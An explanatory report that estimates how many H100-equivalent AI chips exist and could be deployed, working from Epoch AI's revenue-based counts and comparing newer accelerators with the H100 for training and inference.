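# How many H100-class AI chips could be deployed, and how much capability they would buy

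## What an H100 is and what has to be estimated

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, became so common that analysts now measure the world's supply of AI computing power in H100s. How much that supply could grow depends on chip factories, budgets and electricity. It is harder to estimate how much more capable AI would become as a result.

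A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) with a procedure for combining them with an input. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a grid of parameters by a grid of inputs and adds up the products. The multiplications barely depend on one another, so a chip that does many thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. The H100 has 528 Tensor Cores, which are circuits specialised for multiplying matrices and summing the results (NVIDIA, 2022).

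### FLOP, training and inference

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures how fast a chip performs it. The amounts are so large that people write them in powers of ten, where 1e15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. According to a 2024 forecast by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, OpenAI trained its 2019 language model GPT-2 with about 2e21 FLOP and GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2e25, ten thousand times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP.

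Training is the computation that produces a model. The model reads text in short pieces, or tokens, predicts what comes next, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly. The standard estimate of the cost is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Two of the six operations go on making the prediction and four on working out the adjustments. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8e25 FLOP, which implies some 15.6 trillion tokens.

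Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for users. It needs only the prediction step, so it takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8e14 FLOP, which is less than one second of an H100's rated output. Total inference computation is large because models produce so many answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI serves around a billion users and that in 2025 it split its computing power about evenly between inference and research and development.

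Developers need many chips at once to train a large model in a reasonable time. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a single H100 would have taken 1,200 years to train Llama 3.1. Meta used 16,000 of them and finished in 72 days. Training for years on a smaller cluster would produce an outdated model because better algorithms keep arriving, and Epoch AI thinks runs of more than a year are unlikely for this reason. Larger training runs therefore need more chips, as does serving more users. The largest single data centre held the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's records.

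### The H100's specification

| Property | H100 | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16-bit precision | about 1e15 FLOP/s | Speed of training and inference |
| Peak speed at 8-bit precision | about 2e15 FLOP/s | The same, with coarser numbers |
| Memory | 80 GB | How much of a model fits on one chip |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | How fast parameters reach the arithmetic circuits |
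| Link to neighbouring chips | 900 GB per second | How well chips work as a group |
| Maximum power, chip alone | 700 W | Cooling and electricity |
| Power with its share of the data centre | about 1,700 W | How many chips a site can run |

These figures are for the SXM version, which mounts directly on a server board. Nvidia also sells the H100 on plug-in cards, which are slower.

Precision is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Fewer bits mean more rounding, but an 8-bit number takes half the storage of a 16-bit one and the H100 processes it twice as fast. Meta trained Llama 3.1 at 16 bits. Major developers now widely use 8-bit formats for training as well as inference.

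NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Both figures have an asterisk because they assume "sparsity", a feature that doubles the rated speed when a network's parameters contain zeros in a particular regular pattern. Most estimates of AI computing power use the "dense" figures, which exclude sparsity and are half as large. Comparing a newer chip's dense speed with the H100's sparse speed therefore understates the newer chip's relative speed by half.

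One H100 often cannot run a large model because the model does not fit in its memory. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the chip's 80 GB can hold 40 billion parameters and nothing else. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB, so it needs at least eleven H100s, which must constantly exchange intermediate results.

The last row of the table is derived from the chip's own draw of 700 W. Processors, memory and network equipment in the servers roughly double that draw (a factor of 1.96), and cooling and power distribution add another 20%. Multiplying 700 W by 1.96 and by 1.2 gives 1,646 W, which Epoch AI rounds to 1,700 W. At that figure, a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, overhead included, would run about 590,000 H100s. Epoch AI uses a slightly higher overhead when it estimates the power that all AI chips need. It multiplies chip power by 2.5, which would give 1,750 W for an H100.

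### The H100 as a unit of account

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put Nvidia's H100 sales at about 890,000 in 2023 and 2.7 million in 2024 (the 2024 figure includes the H200, a version with more memory). In the last quarter of 2023, the H100 supplied roughly four-fifths of the new computing power in that dataset, which for 2023 covers only Nvidia and Google. Buyers, journalists and researchers got used to counting in H100s, and they still do, though the chip no longer dominates. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and a successor, the B300, brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The next generation, Vera Rubin, earned $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov's November 2026 article *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates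 $20 billion*.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower than the H100, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 Trainium2 chips as one H100-equivalent.

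The choice of precision often doesn't affect the ratio, because most chips double their speed when the number of bits halves. Nvidia's older A100, for example, equals 0.32 of an H100 at both 16 bits and 8 bits. Errors arise when the chip's speed and the H100's speed are measured at different precisions. In 2024 Amazon was about to offer clusters of 100,000 Trainium2 chips with a combined peak of 65e18 FLOP/s, but the precision was unclear from the report of the plan. Epoch AI calculated that a cluster equalled 66,000 H100s if the figure was for 16-bit arithmetic and 33,000 if it was for 8-bit. The later ratio of 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100 agrees with the higher number. A count of H100-equivalents should therefore state its precision. Counts that don't now usually refer to dense 8-bit arithmetic.

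A deeper weakness of the unit is that it counts only peak arithmetic. Running a model also requires moving its parameters out of memory and passing results between chips, and newer hardware has improved at this faster than at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are a reasonable measure for training, but they understate how much the newest chips add for inference.

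### From chips to capability

The whole estimate is a chain of multiplications:

computation = number of chips × performance per chip × one developer's share × running time

Performance per chip here means the speed a chip achieves on a real workload, which is always below its peak speed. Utilisation is the achieved speed divided by the peak. At their peak 16-bit speed, Meta's 16,000 H100s would have finished training Llama 3.1 in about 27 days. They took 72 days, so utilisation was about 38%.

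The same calculation shows roughly how much computation a leading developer could do at the end of 2025. Chip companies had by then sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running, allowing three months for installation, and that OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them, or 11%. At 2e15 FLOP/s each and 38% utilisation, 1.7 million H100-equivalents perform about 1.1e28 FLOP in 100 days, more than twenty times the computation used to train Grok 4.

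No developer would spend its entire fleet in this way. Half of OpenAI's went to inference, and in 2024 most of the research half went to experiments, with only the rest going to the final training runs of released models. The share of computing power that goes into a training run is one of the least certain parts of the estimate. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI supposed that by 2030 the best-supplied company might hold a third of all AI computing power and put 80% of it into one training run, or 26% of the world's total. OpenAI's entire research and development used about 5% of the total at the end of 2025. These percentages differ by a factor of five, as large a difference as several years of factory construction might make.

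The next step is to estimate how much capability the computation provides, which depends as much on algorithms as on chips. A better training method reaches the same level of ability with fewer operations, so researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. With ten times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. It is much less clear how much a thirtyfold increase would add to the tasks a model can do.

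The first factor, the number of chips, depends on a few companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the world's AI accelerators. All but Huawei rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make the processors; US export controls have pushed Huawei into a separate manufacturing chain. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory into a finished accelerator. TSMC and the memory makers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features on the silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), output grows only as fast as the slowest link in this supply chain.

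Factory output, money and electricity each cap the number of chips that can be deployed. An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, not counting the servers and buildings around it. The caps are measured in finished chips, dollars and watts, so an estimator has to convert all three into H100-equivalents before comparing them. The lowest cap is the number of chips that can be deployed. As an invented example, suppose that in some year factories could supply 30 million H100-equivalents, buyers could pay for 25 million and data centres could power 20 million. Only 20 million would go into service, and a new chip factory would not raise that number until somebody built more power plants.

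The caps influence one another. The电 power cap depends partly on money, because a developer willing to pay for gas turbines or solar farms can have new supply within three to five years. Epoch AI put the cost of powering the chips in a 2030 training run at about 40% of the cost of the chips. The lowest cap can also change. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first and chip manufacturing second. By late 2025, it judged that HBM was perhaps the tightest input to chip production. In May 2026, with the industry's capital expenditure approaching $1 trillion a year, it warned that once the leading developers have taken up most of the world's existing supply of computing power, they could keep quadrupling their own every year only if that spending more than doubled annually.

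## Counting the accelerators that already exist

Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they sell. They report revenue every quarter, so Epoch AI uses that to estimate the number of chips.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation for Nvidia, the largest seller. For each chip model,

H100-equivalents = revenue ÷ average price × speed relative to an H100

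The revenue comes from the "compute" line of Nvidia's data-centre accounts, which leaves out most networking equipment. Epoch AI subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models based on statements to investors by Nvidia's executives. The executives indicated, for instance, that the B300 made up two-thirds of sales of the Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Nvidia has no public price list, so the average prices come from press reports and analysts.

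Epoch AI estimates that from July to September 2025, Nvidia earned about $23.3 billion from the B300 at an average price of $43,000, which implies sales of 541,000 chips. Each is 2.53 times as fast as an H100 in dense 8-bit arithmetic, so they supplied 1.37 million H100-equivalents. The B200 brought in $12.8 billion at $37,000 each, which implies 347,000 chips, or 877,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia also sold 127,000 H100s and H200s. It sold 17,000 H20s, which are slowed down to comply with US export rules for China, and these added only 2,600 H100-equivalents. In total, Nvidia sold 1.03 million chips, or 2.37 million H100-equivalents.

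Any error in the assumed price causes an error in the chip count. Epoch AI estimates that the B300's average price is between $38,000 and $49,000, and the same revenue would buy 612,000 chips at the lower price and 475,000 at the higher one. Timing adds a smaller error, because Nvidia's financial quarters end a month later than calendar quarters, so Epoch AI has to assume that sales ran at a constant rate within each financial quarter.

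Adding the other four large designers gives this picture:

| Designer | Chips sold, July–September 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the quarter's computing power | Share of all computing power sold, 2022 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,030,000 | 2,370,000 | 64% | 67% |
| Google | 780,000 | 800,000 | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon | 325,000 | 220,000 | 6% | 6% |
| AMD | 114,000 | 200,000 | 5% | 6% |
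| Huawei | 200,000 | 130,000 | 4% | 4% |
| Total | 2,450,000 | 3,720,000 | | |

The Amazon row uses Epoch AI's revised estimate of 650,000 Trainium2 chips for the second half of 2025, split evenly between two quarters.

Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Huang disclosed that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which suggests that it assigns slightly too much revenue to the older generation. Huang's slide put the Blackwell number at 6 million because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Multiplying that 6 million by the speed of a whole B200 would give twice the actual computing power.

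The evidence for the other designers is thinner. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that was for custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for 90% of that portion, or roughly $12 billion. Nobody publishes TPU prices either, so Epoch AI estimates them by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and assuming that Broadcom keeps a gross margin of about 60%. A TPUv7 that costs around $5,000 to make would then sell for about $12,000. AMD disclosed that its accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters it combines their revenue with that of ordinary server processors. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' unit counts, which differ widely.

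Estimates of computing power can depend more on the assumed mix of chip models than on the number of chips. In January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, new assumptions about how quickly Google moved to newer TPUs raised the estimate of its TPUs' computing power by 36%, while the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%.

### How large the total is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's accounts then ran only to October 2025, and including the rest of the year brings the total to about 20 million. Roughly 20 million physical chips had also shipped by late 2025. The two totals match by coincidence, because many weak chips, such as Google's older TPUs, offset a smaller number of powerful ones. Chips sold from July to September 2025 were more powerful on average, worth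 about 1.5 H100s each.

A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is 32 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, with the Amazon revision, add up to about 12.2 million by the end of June 2025, and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 large sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power, which implies a higher total of 44 million. But some of those sites are still under construction, so the 12 million may include chips not yet installed.

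Google's supply has grown especially fast. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third financial quarter of 2026, which ended around the start of August, about 65% more than in the quarter before. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Somala and You (2026) estimate that the computing power shipped grew even faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the mix shifted to more powerful models. Google had bought almost as many TPUs, 780,000, in July to September 2025, but those provided only 800,000 H100-equivalents.

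### Growth of the stock and growth of additions

The stock is all the computing capacity that exists at a given date, and additions are the capacity that chip companies sell in a quarter or a year. Their growth rates are easy to confuse. Epoch AI reports that the stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was rushing out H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

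Epoch AI presents the 3.3 figure as growth in total capacity but obtained it by fitting a trend line to quarterly sales, so it averages the surge of 2023 with the slower growth since. Capacity would grow at the same rate as sales if sales had grown at a constant rate for many years. Instead, summing the quarterly sales shows that capacity more than quadrupled in 2024, tripled in 2025, and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

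The slowdown follows from arithmetic. Over a year, the stock is multiplied by

1 + (the year's additions ÷ the stock at the start of the year)

The stock was about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and chip companies added about 14 million in 2025, tripling the stock to 21 million. If additions then grew 2.5-fold every year, they would reach 35 million in 2026, bringing the stock to 56 million, 2.7 times its 2025 level. Additions of 87.5 million in 2027 would bring it to 143.5 million, 2.6 times its 2026 level. The stock would grow faster than additions at first because it started out small relative to them, but its annual growth would fall towards 2.5-fold.

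Over four years, growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies the starting figure by 119, while growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies it by 39. The lower rate is the better starting point for a projection because it describes recent sales. Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant, and Nvidia was between chip generations at the time. Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026 and recorded its first Rubin revenue the following quarter.

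### Who holds the chips

At the end of 2025, Google owned the most AI computing power because of its TPUs. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the other three of the four largest owners. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so adding the chips OpenAI uses to those Microsoft owns would count many chips twice.

Epoch AI estimates how much the leading developers were using in December 2025:

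| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five together used about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the 16 million then running. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory have wide intervals because their parent companies also need chips for other products, and Google rents many out. The remaining chips did work such as ranking posts and advertisements, running smaller companies' models and serving cloud customers.

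OpenAI's fleet is the easiest to follow over time, because OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its electrical capacity year by year. Its capacity rose from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW a year after that. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Power rose between nine- and tenfold in two years while computing power rose 17-fold, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A gigawatt supported about 515,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 917,000 in 2025, so applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 fleet would undercount it by more than 40%.

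Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

### Errors in the count

Epoch AI's 90% intervals for one chip model in one quarter typically run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Other errors come from what a count includes.

Unsold chips inflate any estimate based on factory output, but not one based on revenue, because they haven't brought in any. The gap between output and sales can be large for an unpopular product. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, and by the middle of that year it had written off $361 million of Gaudi inventory.

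Chips that customers have bought but not yet switched on are a bigger problem. Epoch AI tries to count chips delivered and ready for installation. It allows three months for installation, which reduces 20 million H100-equivalents sold to 16 million running. Even this short delay removes a fifth of the total because sales grow so quickly. When additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter always accounts for about 20% of everything ever sold. A six-month delay would remove 37%.

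Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired, which also makes its count too high. It estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. So far, retirements make little difference. Everything sold in 2022 and 2023 came to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so scrapping all of it would have reduced the total at the end of 2025 by 8%. Early failures matter slightly more. Weighted by computing power, the average chip was less than a year old at that date, so if 10% of chips failed each year without replacement, the total would be a little under 10% too high. Retirements would matter much more if sales stopped growing. With constant sales and a four-year life, a quarter of the stock would wear out every year, and new chips would only replace it.

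Chips also stop being used to train frontier models before they are retired. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Older chips can still run models for users, so they belong in the stock, but developers may not want them for their next large training run.

Smuggling changes the national totals much more than the world total. Nvidia books the revenue no matter where its chips end up, so a smuggled chip is already in the count, but probably under the wrong country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is 3% of the world's stock but about a third of China's.

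Epoch AI's count leaves out some chip designers. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own accelerators, most of them far weaker than an H100, and Microsoft, Cerebras and Groq have also produced AI chips. Epoch AI believes the omitted designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

Counting data centres misses far more chips than counting sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset captured only 10–20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI's survey had reached 44% by September 2026, with 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculated its coverage by comparing its dataset with chip production and sales, so dividing the dataset's total by that percentage to estimate world capacity would only give back the sales estimate.

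Guessing a company's total from a partial count can produce large errors, as Epoch AI found with Amazon. Satellite images and company statements pointed to about 1 million Trainium2 chips at two Amazon campuses at the end of 2025. Epoch AI judged that these were only part of Amazon's fleet and estimated 2.5 million in all. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its figure to match, which lowered its estimate of the world total by about 740,000 H100-equivalents.

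## Comparing newer chips with the H100

The world total in H100-equivalents depends on how many H100s each newer chip counts as, which varies with the workload. The table lists the specifications used in the comparison, with dense speeds in units of 1e15 FLOP/s.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W | $34,000 |
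| H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W | – |
| B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W | $37,000 |
| B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W | $43,000 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 1,800–2,300 W | – |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | – | $12,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 1.3 | – | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s | – | – |

A dash means the chip lacks the format or no dependable figure is public. The B200 and B300 speeds are one-eighth of the totals for eight-chip servers in Nvidia's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) and on Nvidia's page for the B300 server. Most of the Rubin figures come from a preliminary Nvidia specification. Rubin's power range comes from a weaker source, AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*. The H100's price is its release price, and the other prices are Epoch AI's estimates. The TPUv7's $12,000 is what Google pays its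 supplier, so it isn't comparable with Nvidia's selling prices.

Nvidia also sells the B200 and B300 in racks of 72 linked chips, under the names GB200 and GB300. The rack versions run about 11% faster than the versions in eight-chip servers, and the power limits in the table are for the rack versions. Epoch AI uses the rack speed, so it counts a B200 or B300 as 2.53 H100s. At the server speed, each would count as 2.27.

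### Reading makers' speeds

Chipmakers' headline speeds usually assume sparsity, and halving them no longer always gives the dense speed. At 4 bits, the B300 reaches 18e15 FLOP/s with sparsity and 13.5e15 without. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, Rubin's headline speed of 50e15 also assumes sparsity. Its dense speed is 35e15. Halving the headline figures would understate both chips' dense speeds by about 30%.

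Some published comparisons mix dense and sparse figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 8-bit speeds of 4.5e15 for the B200 and 10e15 for the B300. The apparent doubling arises because the B200 figure is dense, while the B300 figure evidently assumes sparsity. NVIDIA gives the same sparse total, 72e15, for eight chips of either kind.

Precision matters more for Rubin than for earlier chips, because Rubin's speed more than quadruples when precision drops from 16 bits to 8, while theirs only doubles. One Rubin chip therefore equals 4.0 H100s at 16 bits and 8.8 at 8 bits. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so a developer moving from 8-bit work on H100s to 4-bit work on Rubin would get 17.7 times the speed per chip. As Rubin's share of sales grows, totals in H100-equivalents will depend heavily on the precision chosen, and the usual 8-bit figure will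 overstate the gain for anyone who still trains at 16 bits.

### What the H200 shows about memory

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia kept the same processor die, so the two chips have the same arithmetic speed and the H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, even though it is much better at serving models.

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, takes up 70 GB at 8 bits. An H100 can read the parameters about 48 times a second, so it can write at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. At that rate, it uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. The H200 can read the parameters 69 times a second, so it can write 1.4 times as fast.

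Operators avoid most of this waste by answering requests in batches, so the chip can use each parameter it reads for every request in the batch. But each request needs its own memory for a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the tokens so far. After loading Llama 2 70B, an H100 has 10 GB left for these caches and an H200 has 71 GB. NVIDIA ran the model with batches of 8 requests on an H100 and 32 on an H200, and found the H200 1.9 times as fast. On GPT-3 175B, with batches of 64 and 128 respectively, the H200 was 1.6 times as fast. NVIDIA chose these tests to sell the H200, so 1.9 is probably near the top of the range for models of this size.

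The advantage can be larger when a model only just fits in the newer chips' memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 GB at 16 bits, including overhead. A server with eight H200s has enough memory, at 1,128 GB, but one with eight H100s has only 640 GB.

During training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads a parameter, so arithmetic usually takes longer than reading. An H200 is therefore equivalent to about one H100 for training.

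### Long-run trends

Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, doubling roughly every 18 months. Recent chips are close to this trend. At that rate, performance would grow 6.6-fold over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, which is between the actual gains of 4.0-fold at 16-bit precision and 8.8-fold at 8-bit precision.

Performance per dollar has improved more slowly because newer chips cost more. It has grown 32% a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every 2.5 years. At the prices in the table, the B200 provides 2.1 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the H100 did at its release two years earlier, slightly better than the trend. Epoch AI also reports that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, Nvidia's flagship of 2016, whereas the trend would give only a fivefold gain over the six years between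 them. The difference is probably due to Tensor Cores and lower precision, which a trend at a fixed precision would mostly leave out.

Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year, but also that it doubles about every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. The lower rate fits Epoch AI's other evidence better. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier, which works out at 32% a year. Epoch AI also finds that energy efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate. From 2025 to 2030, efficiency would increase 5.4 times at 40% a year and 3.6 times at 29%.

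The right trend depends on what limits deployment. If the limit is money, the gain is 32% a year, and if it is electricity, about 30%. Using the 1.6-fold yearly improvement per chip for a fixed budget or power supply would greatly overstate the result, because part of that improvement comes from making chips that are larger, cost more and use more power. The 1.6-fold trend does help estimate how many chips companies must make. Computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year, so if each chip improves 1.6-fold, the number of chips must also grow about 1.6-fold.

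### Where the gains come from

The B200 is faster than the H100 mainly because it contains more silicon. It has two dies in one package, while the H100 has one, and each die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC makes both chips with variants of the same 5 nm-class process. The rack version of the B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, so each die is only about a quarter faster. The rack version's maximum power is 1.7 times the H100's.

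Nvidia then made the B300 on the same process as the B200, with the same number of dies. Its dense 4-bit speed is 50% higher, and its 8-bit speed is unchanged. To achieve this, Nvidia cut the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, from 40e12 to 1.39e12 FLOP/s. Power rose by another 200 W.

Rubin again has two large dies, but TSMC makes them on its denser 3 nm process. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* gives a total of 336 billion transistors. The H100's die has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA H200 NVL*, which describes a card with the same die. Rubin therefore has 4.2 times as many transistors on about twice the silicon, so its transistors are about 2.1 times as dense. The whole gain from the H100 to Rubin, over two generations, divides roughly as follows:

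| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More silicon per package | 2.0 |
| Denser transistors | 2.1 |
| Design and clock speed, at 16 bits | 0.96 |
| Design that favours 8-bit over 16-bit arithmetic | 2.2 |
| Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic | 2.0 |
| All together | 17.7 |

The split between silicon and density is approximate, because Rubin's package also includes two small dies for input and output. But at 16 bits Rubin does no more arithmetic per transistor than the H100, so all of its 16-bit gain comes from having more transistors.

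Packages can keep growing for some time, but adding dies doesn't make computation much cheaper. A package with four dies uses twice as much silicon as one with two, needs roughly twice the power, and probably costs nearly twice as much. A factory with a fixed output of wafers can't produce more total computing power by putting more dies in each package. Denser transistors do increase the computing power from each wafer, and these gains can continue until transistors stop shrinking.

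There is less room left to speed up chips by lowering precision. Common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and each halving roughly doubled the speed. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and that formats have "little or no room to shrink further". Developers who still train at 8 or 16 bits could get one more speedup by learning to train at 4. Designers can also keep shifting chip area from high-precision to low-precision circuits, as Nvidia did in the B300, until little high-precision area is left.

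### The Inference Performance Index

Newer chips share the H200's advantage in serving models, but to a much greater degree. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index to measure this advantage. According to Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. It estimates how much work a chip can do on fixed workloads and expresses the result in GB300s. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index rates a GB300 at roughly 25 H100s on agentic workloads. A GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s of an H100.

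The GB300 has 3.6 times the H100's memory, 2.4 times its memory bandwidth and twice its link speed, but no single specification is 25 times better. Fast links also join 72 GB300s, which hold about 20,700 GB between them, compared with only eight H100s, which hold 640 GB. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 1,600 GB at 8 bits. It needs at least three H100 servers, which have to exchange results over a slower network, and the parameters fill most of their memory. In a GB300 rack, the same model leaves about 19,000 GB for key-value caches. Agents need that space because they work through long tasks and accumulate a lot of text. On the index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server. Both use the same silicon, so the difference shows the effect of linking more chips.

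Li combined the index with chip sales to get the 4.6-fold annual growth in agentic inference capacity, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. Over the year, chip companies added 1.6 times the original computing power and 3.6 times the original inference capacity. Per unit of 8-bit computing power, the new chips therefore provided 3.6 ÷ 1.6 = 2.25 times as much inference capacity as the older stock. A GB300 is about ten times better than an H100 by this measure. The average gain was probably smaller because the older stock already included many GB200s and some of the new chips were not GB300s.

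Benchmarks on real hardware also show a large gap. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a 20-fold advantage for the GB300 over Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis of how many active agents a system can support. The ratio depends on the model, though. NVIDIA says that on a coding test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, GB300 racks produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as H200 servers with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3. One likely reason is that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1,400 GB at 4 bits, doesn't fit in the memory of eight H200s, while DeepSeek V4 Pro does, at 800 GB.

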